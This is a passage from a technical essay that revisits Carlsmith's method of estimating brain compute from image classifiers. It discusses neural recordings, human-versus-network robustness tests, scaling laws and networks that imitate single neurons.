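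In the first tenth of a second, the side on which the pattern appeared affected only about 0.5% of neurons across the brain, and no more than about 10% even in the visual cortex. Many of the other 90% probably respond to parts of the screen where the pattern never appeared, so this doesn't mean that they do something else. The evidence about movement is harder to dismiss. Meshulam and colleagues could work out the speed of the wheel from neural activity in 163 of the 201 areas they analysed, and one of the higher visual areas was among those with the strongest signals. In most areas, more than half the neurons tracked at least one movement of the nose, paws, pupils or tongue. The researchers could also tell from V1 which way the mouse was about to turn the wheel, although that analysis didn't separate the mouse's choice from the position of the pattern.

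Other surveys support this. Technology Networks' *Nine Out of Ten Visual Neurons Don't Work The Way We Thought* describes an Allen Institute survey of nearly 60,000 neurons in the mouse visual system. *Global change in brain state during spontaneous and forced walk in Drosophila* cites similar effects of movement in animals from nematodes to mammals, including in areas researchers had thought were purely sensory.

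Part of what the formula counts as noise is also shared between areas. In *Trial-by-trial inter-areal interactions in visual cortex*, Hidalgo, Dellaferrera and colleagues (2025) predicted the activity of neurons in one visual area from activity in another. They found that the areas vary together for reasons unrelated to the stimulus, which would not happen if each neuron's noise were independent. The evidence is weaker for monkeys than for mice because, as a reviewer pointed out, all the monkey data came from one animal.

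A signal can be widespread without needing much computation, so p need not be tiny. Adding a signal about running to a V1 neuron's activity could take as little as one extra multiply-add. The movement itself is produced mostly by other areas, which the estimate for the whole brain already allows for. Signals about position in a maze and unseen motion need more computation, because the cortex has to combine what the eyes receive with some kind of model of the world. Most of the evidence about movement and position comes from mice, and primates may mix these signals into V1 less.

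### The 7% figure

Carlsmith makes one attempt to get a number for p from recordings, in an endnote. He supposes that for half of the neurons in V1, the picture explains about 28% of the variance, and that classifier features can predict about 50% of that. Counting nothing for the other neurons gives

**50% × 28% × 50% = 7%**

of the variance in V1.

The first 50% is too low. Cadena and colleagues recorded 307 neurons and analysed 166, which is 54%. But 45 of the neurons they left out came from sessions with too few repeated pictures, so nobody knows how well those neurons responded. Of the 262 that they could assess, 166 (63%) had at least 15% explainable variance. With unrounded figures, the calculation becomes

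**63.4% × 28.5% × 51.6% = 9.3%**

The other 96 neurons each had less than 15% explainable variance. If the classifier could predict the same share of that variance, these neurons would add less than three percentage points, so the total for V1 is between 9% and 12%.

A larger study in mice gives a figure closer to Carlsmith's half. *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons* reports that 14,504 of 29,608 V1 neurons, or 49%, responded reliably enough to analyse. The two studies can't be compared exactly, because the mouse recordings measured light from a calcium indicator instead of electrical spikes. In *Towards a simplified model of primary visual cortex*, Fengtong Du says the models from this work explain about 70% of the variance in V1. That is well above the 50% in Carlsmith's calculation, but the models were trained on those recordings, so their score doesn't show how much of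 V1's activity relates to naming objects.

Taking 9% of V1 as the value of p, instead of 1%, would lower the corrected estimate in Carlsmith's high scenario from between 7e16 and 7e17 FLOP/s to between 7e15 and 7e16, but it would wrongly treat a share of the variance as a share of the computation. Cadena and colleagues also tested a bank of Gabor filters, simple edge detectors that neuroscientists were using to model V1 long before deep learning. We can work out how much arithmetic each model needs from the sizes of its filters. The table leaves out the final weighted sum for each neuron, which takes much less arithmetic.

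| Model of V1 | Explainable variance predicted | FLOPs per picture (40 by 40 pixels) |
|---|---|---|
| Gabor filters | 45.6% | 1.1e6 |
| Three-layer network trained on the recordings | 49.8% | 3.7e7 |
| First five layers of VGG-19 | 51.6% | 3.6e8 |

VGG-19 predicts only six percentage points more than the Gabor filters but uses over 300 times as much arithmetic. If we set p by these scores, the two models would have nearly the same p but give estimates for V1 that differ by a factor of almost 300. The Gabor filters can't identify objects, so most of the 7% or 9% reflects something much simpler than image classification.

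Another result from the same experiment supports this. Cadena and colleagues fitted their models to responses to the crudest textures, which look more like noise than photographs, and the models predicted responses to real photographs about as well as before. What the classifier's features capture in V1 therefore doesn't seem to depend on the picture containing objects.

The score also depends on how researchers fit the features to the neurons. For VGG-19, the weighted sum for each neuron has 25,600 weights. Cadena and colleagues added penalties that push most of these weights towards zero. Without them, the score dropped from 52% to 33%. The network and the neurons were the same in both cases, so p can't have changed.

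Variance can also mislead in the other direction. Suppose a neuron fires a few times a minute, whenever a familiar face appears in a crowd. It adds very little to the variance, but recognising the face may take more computation than anything else the region does. Carlsmith did not rely on the 7% figure. The recordings are good evidence that classifiers and V1 overlap enough to measure, but they aren't enough to determine whether p should be 1% or 50%.

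### Whether good prediction shows shared function

Kording argues more generally that a model can predict neural activity without showing what the neurons compute. He accepts that simple models can describe about 30% of the variance in V1 activity, but points out that someone could describe half of the variance in the activity of a computer's transistors just by knowing that the computer is off at night, without learning anything about what it calculates. He suggests that some V1 neurons may stay silent until certain features in an image set off a particular kind of analysis. Researchers who saw these neurons respond to edges would conclude that they were edge detectors.

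Bashivan's experiment answers part of this objection. The network helped design images that drove chosen sites in V4, whereas knowing when a computer is off doesn't help anyone design an input that switches on a chosen transistor. This shows that the network had captured what those sites respond to, though it doesn't show what the rest of the brain does with their output.

Yamins and James DiCarlo have suggested that there may be only a few efficiently learnable ways for a layered network to recognise objects. Evolution and machine learning would then find similar ones, so classifiers and visual cortex might come to share functions as well as features. If this is right, networks that classify better should also predict neurons better. This held in early comparisons, where networks' accuracy on ImageNet had a correlation of 0.92 with how well they predicted the inferior temporal cortex, though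 the relationship was already weaker among the best classifiers.

Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, found that the trend had then reversed, with more accurate networks becoming worse at predicting neurons in the inferior temporal cortex. The decline appeared in three existing sets of recordings, and again when they tested 135 networks on new recordings from two monkeys. Newer designs, more training data and learning without labels made no difference.

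The new recordings also suggest a reason. The experimenters shifted each picture around while the monkey looked at a fixed point, which let them map the parts that made the neurons fire. The neurons responded to faces, other objects and the surroundings that usually go with faces. In the most accurate classifiers, the units that best matched these neurons responded strongly to the background. The background is often a good clue in ImageNet, so a network can score well by using it in ways the monkey's brain does not.

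Linsley and colleagues reversed much of the decline. They retrained six networks with a method called the neural harmonizer, which penalises a network for relying on different parts of a picture than people do. The human data came from an online game in which players marked the important parts of about 200,000 pictures. The retrained networks predicted the neurons' responses significantly better than any of the standard ones. Linsley and colleagues concluded that the training of today's networks is a much bigger problem than their architecture.

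The most useful of the six for estimating compute is EfficientNet-B0, the smallest member of the family that Carlsmith used. Harmonizing changes a network's weights but not its structure, so a forward pass takes exactly as many FLOPs as before. The harmonized version of EfficientNet-B0 is more like the cortex than the original. If p depended on resemblance, the harmonized version would have a higher p and give a lower estimate for the brain, even though both versions do the same task with the same number of FLOPs.

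The evidence for the reversal is limited. Each monkey saw only 14 pictures in the new recordings, and all 95 neurons came from patches of cortex that respond to faces. The larger comparison of more than 600 networks, described in the section on visual cortex, found that resemblance to neurons levelled off rather than declined as networks grew. Still, neither result suggests that classifiers will keep becoming more like the brain as they improve. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (2025), a later paper, makes the same point.

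In mice, classification may never have been a good guide. *Predicting Single Neuron Responses of the Primary Visual Cortex with Deep Learning* cites a study in which pretraining a network on vision tasks did little to help it predict the responses of mouse neurons. The best models of mouse neurons are trained directly on recordings.

### A model of the mouse visual cortex

The most ambitious of these models comes from Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*. They recorded about 135,000 neurons in the visual cortex of 14 mice watching videos. The model has four parts. One uses the mouse's eye position to estimate what it could see of the screen, and another processes its running and pupil size. The core combines their outputs, using convolutions and a memory of earlier frames. The last part predicts each neuron's activity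 from the core's features at the place in the image that the neuron responds to.

Wang and colleagues trained one core on more than 900 minutes of recordings from eight mice, covering about 66,000 neurons in six visual areas. They then froze it and fitted only the other three parts to new mice. This model needed less than 30 minutes of recordings from a new mouse to reach a score of 0.65, while models trained on one mouse alone needed more than an hour.

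The score is the correlation between predicted and recorded responses, divided by the correlation that a perfect model could reach given the noise. Squaring it gives roughly the share of explainable variance that the model explains, so 0.65 corresponds to about 42%. This is no better than the figures for monkey V1, but the task is harder because the model must predict changing activity during a video instead of a single response to a still picture. On recordings used for an earlier model, the new design was 25 to 46% more accurate.

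The model also predicts responses to kinds of stimuli it wasn't trained on. Wang and colleagues trained it only on natural videos, then tested it on still photographs, drifting stripes, flashing dots, patterned noise and fields of moving dots. The shared core improved predictions for all of them. For drifting stripes, the model passed a score of 0.55 after 16 minutes of video from the new mouse, while models without the shared core needed more than an hour. The primate retina models described earlier, by contrast, didn't generalize between white noise and naturalistic movies.

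More surprisingly, Wang and colleagues used the model to predict anatomy. They applied it to the MICrONS dataset, which combines recordings from more than 70,000 mouse neurons with detailed images of the same tissue. They could predict each excitatory neuron's anatomical type from what the model had learned about its responses. Related studies used the model to predict the shapes of neurons' branches and which neurons connect to each other. This is the best reply so far to Kording's transistor example, because a model that had only learned when the computer was off could not be used to predict how the transistors were wired.

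When Wang and colleagues removed the part of the model that uses running and pupil size, accuracy fell by only 2.8%. This fits the idea that movement signals take little computation to add, but doesn't prove it, because two measurements can't describe everything a mouse does with its face and paws. And if the score mainly measures how well the model predicts responses that repeat from one showing to the next, it leaves out much of what movement does to visual cortex.

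If the model's predictions were good enough, p could be close to 1 for what these areas do while a mouse watches a screen, because the model copies the neurons' output. But the computation per neuron would depend on how many neurons share the core, which was also the main uncertainty with the salamander retina. And the mice were not using their vision to find food or avoid a predator, so even perfect predictions wouldn't show whether the model could support such behaviour.

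### What fraction of a horse's legs does a wheelbarrow automate?

Carlsmith doubts an assumption we have made so far, that p has a true value that better experiments could find. He adapts an analogy from Nick Beckstead and asks what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. There is no true figure, so if someone answered "at least a millionth", a more careful study couldn't correct that to a billionth. Legs and wheelbarrows both help to move loads, but a wheelbarrow isn't part of a leg. Image classifiers may be related to visual cortex in the same way.

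The problem remains even if a region's work divides neatly into tasks. Suppose a region does ten visual tasks. 80% of its computation goes to finding the edges, textures and shapes that all ten tasks use, and another 2% goes to each task separately. If the region stopped naming objects, it would need 2% less computation. If it only named objects, it would still need 82% of the original amount. Either figure could reasonably be called the share used for naming objects, but the resulting estimates for the brain differ by a factor of 41.

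Carlsmith mentions a version of the first figure, how many fewer neurons the region would need if evolution rebuilt it without the task, but he finds such questions hard to answer. The second figure is often more useful for estimating compute. A network that names objects has to find edges and shapes first, and if its other tasks can use the same features, adding all nine would increase its compute by only 22%. EfficientDet and DINOv3 both share computation across tasks in this way. Cadena and colleagues also note that features learned for naming objects have proved useful for many other visual tasks.

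This is a reason to think Carlsmith's 1% is too low, and perhaps his 10% as well, but it only applies to tasks that can use the same features. A classifier can ignore an object's position and distance, so a network that also had to guide a hand might need different features from the start. Nobody has shown that a network could learn during use, or predict what will happen next, using mostly the same computation it uses to name objects.

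The usual reply to the wheelbarrow question is Carlsmith's general point that the method only requires the network to match the brain region's performance, not its mechanism. Similarly, a haulage company that wants to replace its horses needs to know what loads have to go where and what a vehicle that can carry them costs, but not how much of a leg each wheel replaces.

A requirement that the network match the brain's mechanism would also be hard to apply consistently. Carlsmith gives the example of a 1970s microprocessor, the MOS 6502, playing the video game *Donkey Kong*. To play the game the way the chip does, a simulation might have to copy every transistor, or only the logic gates, or only the part that adds numbers. Each choice gives a different number of FLOP/s, and he sees no principled way to pick one. The brain has at least as many levels to choose from. We don't have to choose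 a level if we only require the simulation to play the game as well as the chip does.

This reply works well for a whole person or a whole job, where we can say what good performance is. It works less well for one brain region, because someone still has to define what the region must deliver. For the retina, that is the signal in the optic nerve. Kording thinks vision has no such definition. People use vision to judge whether they can grasp and hold a bottle, as well as to identify it, and the full list of uses depends on what the rest of the brain needs. He thinks the only way to find out what vision must deliver is to build a system that learns all of it.

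If someone built such a system, we would no longer have to guess p. Suppose a robot using one vision network could find its way around an unfamiliar kitchen, catch a falling cup and learn where the plates go as well as a person. That network would have a p close to 1 for everything people use vision for in a kitchen, even if none of its features matched a neuron. Until then, p is partly a forecast of how much more computation the missing tasks will need, and brain recordings can improve that forecast only to a limited extent.

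## Whether available networks match human performance, and what closing the gap would cost

The performance multiplier g corrects for networks that do the right task but do it worse than people. In 2020 Carlsmith tried values of 10, 100 and 1,000, with several shortcomings of image classifiers in mind. They did badly on photographs unlike those in their training data, made mistakes after tiny changes to a picture, covered too few kinds of object and took in too little detail. Some of these gaps have since closed, and researchers have measured how slowly others shrink as networks grow.

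### Comparing people and networks fairly

The usual figure for human performance on ImageNet, 94.9%, is a poor standard. It comes from one person who labelled 1,500 pictures, with five guesses for each. ImageNet's categories include more than a hundred breeds of dog, so the score partly reflects how well that person had learned the categories.

Some of the networks' apparent errors are also due to wrong labels in the test. In 2020 Lucas Beyer and colleagues collected new human labels for ImageNet's test pictures, which are a better guide to a model's accuracy according to *Diverse, Difficult, and Odd Instances (D2O)* (2023). Relabelling has continued for years, as the title of *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) suggests. Because of these label errors, a small lead over a person is very weak evidence that a network is better at the task.

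Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, designed a fairer test. They replaced ImageNet's 1,000 categories with 16 everyday ones, such as dog, car and chair. People and networks saw the same pictures and chose from the same 16 answers. To get a network's answer, the researchers added up its probabilities for all the ImageNet categories within each everyday one, so every breed of terrier counted towards "dog".

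Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a patch of visual noise for another 200. The noise cuts off most of the feedback from later brain areas to earlier ones, a kind of feedback the tested networks lacked. A network that beats people under these conditions may therefore still do worse than someone who has time to look again. But a longer look uses more of the brain's time, so a comparison with slower viewing should use a lower run rate r.

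### Distorted pictures and reliance on texture

Geirhos and colleagues distorted the pictures in twelve ways and collected 82,880 answers from people. Removing or changing the colours made little difference to people or networks. People did slightly better than all three networks at low contrast, and much better with blur, rotation and random noise. When the noise was strong, ResNet-152 classified almost every picture as a bottle.

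The researchers then trained new networks on distorted pictures. Each network beat people on the distortion it was trained on, but the skill hardly carried over to other distortions. A network trained on every distortion except one kind of speckled noise got only 11 to 14% right on that noise, where chance was about 6%. Its training had included the experiment's other kind of noise, which looks much the same to people. A network trained on the excluded noise got more than 70% right.

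Three years later, in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) tested 90 people and 52 models on 17 sets of altered pictures, again showing people each picture for 200 milliseconds. The best models now beat people on most of the sets. Training sets ranged from a million pictures to nearly a billion, and more data made the biggest difference.

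The larger training sets come from the web, where blurred and noisy photographs are common, so the models behind this result may have trained on distortions like those in the test. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduced six distortions that are very unlikely to appear online. One rebuilds each picture as a mosaic of other pictures with matching colours, and another breaks it into bent vertical lines. Nineteen students and 58 vision models sorted the distorted pictures into 16 categories.

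The best models far outperformed the best person on pictures covered with stickers, pictures covered with geometric shapes, and pictures with a checkerboard of light and dark squares. On the other three distortions, people and models did about equally well, although people beat every model on the strongest version of the vertical lines. Li and colleagues compared the best person with the best model separately for each condition, so these results may come from different models. The students had 2.5 seconds to look at each picture, much longer than in the earlier experiments, which makes the models' results more impressive.

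Even familiar distortions reduce a network's accuracy somewhat. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) found that a blur like the view through frosted glass cut one widely used model's ImageNet accuracy by 9.4%. People would presumably lose some accuracy too, but the test didn't include them.

Networks also tend to rely more on texture than people do. If a picture combines the outline of one object with the surface of another, people usually go by the outline. In the 2021 experiment, several newer kinds of network gave more weight to shape than older ones, but none matched people. This matters less for g than it may seem, because two of the six new distortions in LAION-C destroy texture almost completely, and the best models still did about as well as people on them.

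Networks and people also make different mistakes. Li and colleagues measured whether people and models get the same pictures wrong. The scores ranged from 0 to 0.4, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A model can match human accuracy on one test despite low agreement, but it may not do so on a new test, because pictures that are easy for people may be hard for the model.

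### Unfamiliar viewpoints and settings

ObjectNet is a set of photographs that Andrei Barbu and colleagues made in 2019 to avoid the usual clues in ImageNet, such as a typical angle or background. Carlsmith reports that recognition systems scored 40 to 45% lower on it than on other tests. By the time he wrote, BiT-L had reached 80% accuracy on ObjectNet when allowed five guesses per picture.

Clutter caused much of the original drop. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) reports that networks did 20 to 30% better when they saw the object alone instead of the whole scene, but a gap of at least 15% remained. Some of the objects were also hard for people, especially in dim light.

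The gap has probably narrowed a good deal. Meta's *Perception Encoder* (2025) averages 86.6% on a group of ImageNet robustness tests without any training on their labelled examples. But it could still have done badly on one of the tests, and few tests of this kind come with human scores.

*A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024) tests people and networks on 147 pictures, about two thirds of which show rotated objects, and offers two labels for each. On one subset, people were right nearly 100% of the time, while the best image-only network got 82%. Guessing would get 50%. The wrong labels came from an EfficientNet classifier's guesses, which may have made the test somewhat harder for networks than for people. Most models that handle both images and language also fell well short of people, but Google's Gemini did not, so at least one available model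 had closed this gap by 2024. Google hasn't published Gemini's size, so we can't calculate how much computing that took.

Newer tests measure the perception of three-dimensional shape directly. *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (2026) compared models with more than 300 people, who did about 25,000 trials in which they had to find the matching object or the odd one out. It attributes the models' human-level performance to training on several views.

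*Hierarchical Abstraction Enables Human-Like 3D Object Recognition in Deep Learning Models* (2025) reduced objects to scattered points in space. People named 86 to 95% of them correctly, and their accuracy fell only slightly as the points became sparser. One network did nearly as well until fewer than about 30% of the points remained, when its accuracy collapsed. A network with a different design got 94.3% right with half of the points and 87.1% with a fifth of them, about as well as people did. If a better design or better training closes a gap like this, we still don't know how much larger the old network would have had to be to close it.

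### Categories and resolution

People may be able to tell apart as many as 30,000 kinds of object, according to an estimate Carlsmith cites, which its author considered generous. They also recognise about 5,000 faces on average, and particular things such as a favourite mug.

Adding categories takes little extra computation if the network can use the same features for all of them. EfficientNet-B2's last step compares about 1,400 features with 1,000 categories, which takes 1.4 million of its 1.0 billion multiply-adds. With 30,000 categories, that step would take 42 million, and the total would rise by only 4%. Telling similar categories apart may need better features, but a tenfold increase in categories doesn't imply a tenfold increase in computation. Recognising one's own mug is a different problem, because the network has to learn it from a few examples, and adding more categories wouldn't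 give it that ability.

A typical classifier also takes in less detail than the eye sends to the brain, but this doesn't affect the experiments described above. In the 2021 study, people and networks saw the same pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, which covered only three degrees of a person's field of view. A network needs a larger input to cover the whole field of view, although people see only the centre of it sharply.

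### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is a picture that someone has changed slightly to make a network misclassify it. The changes are often too small for a person to notice. In 2020 it was unclear whether people had a similar weakness.

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) studied the problem using CIFAR-10, a standard set of very small pictures in ten categories. The best classifiers get nearly all the unaltered pictures right, but the best earlier accuracy on altered ones was about 71%. Bartoldson and colleagues raised it to 73.7%.

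People also misclassified many of the 2,629 altered pictures that the researchers' best network got wrong. Assuming people would classify all the other pictures correctly, their average accuracy would be about 90%. By the same calculation, GPT-4 would score about 85%. The researchers judged 727 of the 2,629 pictures invalid because the changes had removed any clear sign of the original object or produced a convincing picture of something else. Without these, the network scored 79.5% and people 96.5%.

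This human study had only three participants, all members of the research team. It also favoured people, because the attack used the network's own workings to find changes that would fool it, and nobody can do the same with a person's brain. The 17-point gap is between a network under attack and people looking at pictures designed to fool the network. Other experiments have found small changes that do fool people, especially when they have little time to look.

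Training against these attacks can make other weaknesses worse. In the 2021 comparison, Geirhos and colleagues found that the more strongly a network had been trained to resist them, the worse it handled ordinary distortions. Rotating the image by 90 degrees cut accuracy by 50%.

### Turning a gap into a multiplier

To estimate g from one of these gaps, we need to know how quickly errors fall as a network's running cost rises. In many experiments they fall roughly as a power of the cost:

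**error ∝ cost^(−a)**

**g = (network's error / human error)^(1/a)**

The computation needed to match human performance depends at least as much on the exponent a as on the size of the gap. Suppose a network makes twice as many errors as people, and its error rate is proportional to computation raised to the power −a. Halving the errors takes 2^10, or about 1,000 times the computation, if a is 0.1, and 2^3.3, or about 10 times, if a is 0.3.

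It is also hard to measure. CoAtNet-7 uses 23 times as much computation as CoAtNet-3 and reduces the error on ImageNet from 11.48% to 9.12%, which gives an exponent of about 0.074. At that rate, halving the error would take 12,000 times the computation. But if bad labels account for five percentage points of error in both networks, the error that a better network could remove fell from 6.48% to 4.12%, which gives an exponent of about 0.145. Halving that error would take only about 120 times the computation, so a modest assumption about the labels changes g by a factor of 100. CoAtNet-7 was also trained on more pictures, so we can't credit its larger size with all of the improvement.

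The formula assumes that nobody finds a better way to build or train the network. This assumption can fail badly. AlexNet, which needs about the same computation as EfficientNet-B1, got 43.5% of ImageNet pictures wrong in 2012. By 2019, Desislavov and colleagues report, a version of EfficientNet-B1 trained on additional pictures got only 18.5% wrong. With an exponent of 0.1, the formula would have predicted in 2012 that this improvement needed about 5,000 times the computation.

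### Better training doesn't raise the running cost

If more data or longer training improves the network without making it larger, g stays at 1 however expensive the training was.

In an experiment from LAION-C, for example, Li and colleagues took a large vision transformer (a network that divides a picture into patches and compares them with one another) and trained it further on the six distortions without changing its size.

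| Distortion | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Vertical lines | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Glitches | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Light and dark squares | 88.2% | 97.8% |
| Geometric shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Stickers | 24.6% | 67.4% |

The average error fell from 43% to 12%. With an exponent of 0.1, we would have estimated that this improvement needed about 250,000 times the computation, but each forward pass used the same amount as before. The example overstates the benefit of training, because the network was trained on the same distortions used in the test. Li and colleagues trained it this way only to show that the pictures still contained enough information to identify the objects, and they think the network probably used clues that people don't.

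### Two measured scaling laws

Larger networks are usually trained on more pictures, so a scaling law for training overstates g unless we separate the effects of network size and number of pictures. Abdulkadir Gokce and Martin Schrimpf separated them in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* by training networks of many sizes on different numbers of pictures. They measured how closely the networks behaved like primates by checking, on a test with 240 pictures, whether both confused the same objects with one another.

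The similarity in behaviour rose with training compute according to the formula

**S = 1 − 1.4 × (C / 1e13)^(−0.06)**

where C is the number of FLOPs used in training and a score of 1 is a perfect match. The exponent is tiny. Halving the remaining difference takes about 100,000 times the training compute, and a score of 0.9 would take about 1e32 FLOPs.

The compute needed to run the network grows much less than the compute needed to train it. Gokce and Schrimpf estimate that, as training compute C grows, network size should increase as C^0.3 and the number of training pictures as C^0.7. When C grows by a factor of 100,000, the network becomes about 32 times larger and is trained on about 3,000 times as many pictures. If the compute needed to run the network grows in proportion to its size, g is about 32. Gokce and Schrimpf fitted this split to a combined score for neurons and behaviour, so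 it may not be quite right for behaviour alone, and they warn that their curves may not hold beyond the sizes they tested.

The behaviour score also measures more than g requires, because it is higher for networks that make the same mistakes as primates. A network that never confused any objects would be better at the task but less similar to a primate. So far, though, more accurate networks have also behaved more like primates.

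We can't calculate a compute multiplier from similarity to neurons. The similarity score levels off at 0.48 as compute increases, so no amount of compute would produce a perfect match. *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (2026) found the same levelling off across eight sets of recordings, including brain scans. Training networks partly on the recordings helped, but adding compute to ordinary training did not.

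Bartoldson and colleagues worked out a scaling law for adversarial examples. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on up to 100 million synthetic images, and allowed for differences in image quality. They predict that accuracy will level off at about 90%, close to their estimate for people. Reaching that level would take about 1e30 training FLOPs, which they calculate as 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time.

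Their best network took a little over 1e21 FLOPs to train, so closing the remaining gap would take about a billion times as much compute. In one of their fits, the optimal network size grows as C^0.48, where C is training compute, which would make the network about 20,000 times larger. Their other fits have exponents between 0.47 and 0.56, which would make it 17,000 to 110,000 times larger.

We could reduce the compute needed to run the network by training a smaller one for longer. Bartoldson and colleagues found that a network half the recommended size needs only about 10% more training compute to do equally well. But a network that is too small will never reach the target, however long it trains. The calculation also extrapolates a curve over nine orders of magnitude. Bartoldson and colleagues point out that better methods would change it, and their more efficient settings had already beaten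 the previous best result with a network less than a third of the size.

### How Carlsmith's factors hold up

A network that has already matched people gives a better estimate of g than any of these curves. In the 2021 experiment, a large vision transformer called ViT-L had higher average accuracy than people across the 17 sets of altered pictures. It has about 300 million weights, and in its usual form it divides a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 patches:

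**196 patches × 3.0e8 weights × 2 = 1.2e11 FLOPs**

That is 60 times as much as EfficientNet-B2, the classifier in Carlsmith's calculation. A g of 60 was already enough in 2021 for naming everyday objects after a brief look, even in distorted pictures. A smaller network with better training might do as well.

The table compares this estimate with the others. The figures have different baselines. The adversarial figure is relative to Bartoldson and colleagues' best network, while the figure for similar confusions is relative to any network on the curve.

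| Requirement | Rough increase in running cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 categories instead of 1,000 | 1.04 | Size of the last step in EfficientNet-B2 |
| One input value per ganglion cell | 7 | Ratio of input sizes |
| Half the remaining difference from primates' confusions | 32 | Scaling law |
| Human accuracy across 17 sets of altered pictures | 60 | ViT-L compared with EfficientNet-B2 |
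| Human accuracy on adversarial examples | 20,000 | Scaling law, extended a billionfold |

Carlsmith's factor of 10 for resolution is reasonable if the network has to cover the whole field of view, but it is more than the object-naming tests require. ViT-L's factor of 60 is close to his factor of 100, which comes from BiT-L. But BiT-L trained on far more pictures than EfficientNet-B2, and in the 2021 experiment the extra data helped more than anything else. Part of the factor of 100 therefore probably reflects an improvement that more training data could provide without a larger network.

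Only the adversarial results would justify a factor as large as his 1,000. They would justify an even larger one, but only by a standard that people have never had to meet. If the machine has to do what a person can do in ordinary life, I would give that standard less weight than the tests of distortion and unusual viewpoints. A factor between 10 and 100 fits those tests best, and it leaves his middle scenario for the visual cortex nearly unchanged.

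The estimate could fall further if the network processes fewer pictures per second. The transformer in the LAION-C training experiment needs about 7e11 FLOPs per picture, over 350 times as much as EfficientNet-B2. But people had 2.5 seconds for each of those pictures. At that pace, the transformer would need about 3e11 FLOP/s, only 15 times as much as EfficientNet-B2 at ten pictures a second.

### Counting one shortfall twice

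The same failing can easily be counted in both the coverage share p and the multiplier g. For example, someone might lower p because the visual cortex locates objects and a classifier doesn't, then raise g because classifiers score badly on ObjectNet. Much of that bad score comes from the same inability to locate an object in a cluttered room.

To see how much this could matter, suppose a classifier gets 25% of ordinary pictures wrong, 70% of ObjectNet scenes wrong, and 40% wrong when it sees only the object. Take 25% as the target and 0.1 as the exponent:

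- From whole scenes, g = (70 / 25)^10, or about 30,000.
- From the objects alone, g = (40 / 25)^10, or about 110.

If p already allows for the missing ability to locate objects, the right multiplier is 110. Using 30,000 would make the estimate for the brain about 270 times too high.

The same thing can happen with resolution. A classifier with a small input can't process the whole field of view, which is a reason to lower p. If we've already lowered p for this reason, we have to remove the factor of 7 for resolution from g.

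Choosing the test before setting either number avoids this. If the test includes cluttered rooms, p should include the work of finding objects and g should cover the poor score. If it uses one object at a time, both should leave clutter out. Someone could also make the opposite mistake with learning, leaving it out of p because it seems like a matter of performance and out of g because no test measures it, which would make the estimate too low.

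### Where networks already do better than people

If a network does better than people, a smaller one would be enough to match them, so g can be less than 1. Carlsmith notes that in an early version of the Geirhos experiments, networks beat people by more than five percentage points on undistorted pictures shown for 200 milliseconds. Networks also beat people on three of the six distortions in LAION-C, and on any test that depends on knowing dog breeds.

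With an exponent of 0.3, a network that makes half as many errors as people would have a g of 0.1. An exponent of 0.1 would put g at 0.001, which is hard to believe, because very small networks may fail completely instead of getting steadily worse. Researchers can avoid this extrapolation by training smaller and smaller networks until one does only as well as people, then counting its FLOPs.

A g below 1 on one test doesn't make up for a g above 1 on another. A network that does better than people with stickers but worse with bent vertical lines can't replace them, even if its average is better. For a network to replace people, g has to be large enough for the hardest task we decide to include.

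## Whether a much smaller network could do the same job

A network that matches people shows only that the compute it uses is enough, because a network that uses less might match them too. The performance multiplier accounts for networks that need to be larger. The compute needed can also fall, which lowers the estimate for the brain just as directly. One of the largest reductions so far is in the compute needed to imitate a single neuron.

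### A seven-layer network for one neuron

Beniaguev's 2023 doctoral thesis, *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers*, reprints a 2021 paper written with Idan Segev and Michael London on how large a network has to be to imitate one cell. The cell was a detailed simulation of a large pyramidal neuron from the rat's cortex, with equations for the voltage all along its branches. Using more than 200 hours of simulated activity, the team trained networks to predict the cell's voltage in each millisecond and whether it would spike. The network they settled on has seven layers of 128 channels each and takes in the last 153 milliseconds of input.

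The score for spike predictions measures how often the network gave a higher spike probability to a millisecond with a spike than to a millisecond without one. This network scored 0.9911, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

Carlsmith used the sizes of the layers to calculate how much computation it takes to run the network, and Beniaguev told him the result looked about right. The simulated cell has 1,278 inputs, and in this calculation each layer combines 35 time steps.

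| Layers | Calculation | Multiply-adds per millisecond |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,278 × 35 × 128 | 5.7 million |
| 2 to 7 | 6 × 128 × 35 × 128 | 3.4 million |

The total is about 1e7 multiply-adds per millisecond for each neuron, or 2e10 FLOP/s. EfficientNet-B2 needs the same amount to classify ten pictures a second. At that rate, a brain with 1e11 neurons would need 2e21 FLOP/s, which is 20,000 times the top of the mechanistic range.

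Carlsmith found this suggestive but didn't treat it as strong evidence, because it was a single study, unpublished at the time, and a more thorough search might have found a smaller network. Beniaguev and colleagues also thought a smaller network might exist, and released their data so that others could look for one.

They also found that most of the difficulty came from the NMDA receptors at some of the cell's synapses. These receptors pass more current when the voltage around them is already raised, so neighbouring synapses affect one another. When the team removed the receptors from the simulation, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units and 43 milliseconds of input did just as well.

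Removing six layers from the network reduced the arithmetic by only about a quarter, to 1,278 × 43 × 128 = 7.0 million multiply-adds per millisecond.

The difference between the two networks is much larger if the computer skips multiplications by zero. An input is zero in every millisecond without a spike. If each input spikes once a second, the single-layer network needs about 7e6 additions a second instead of 1.4e10 FLOP/s. The seven-layer network would still need about 7e9 FLOP/s for its later layers, unless many of the values in those layers are also zero.

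### The same neuron with 5,329 weights

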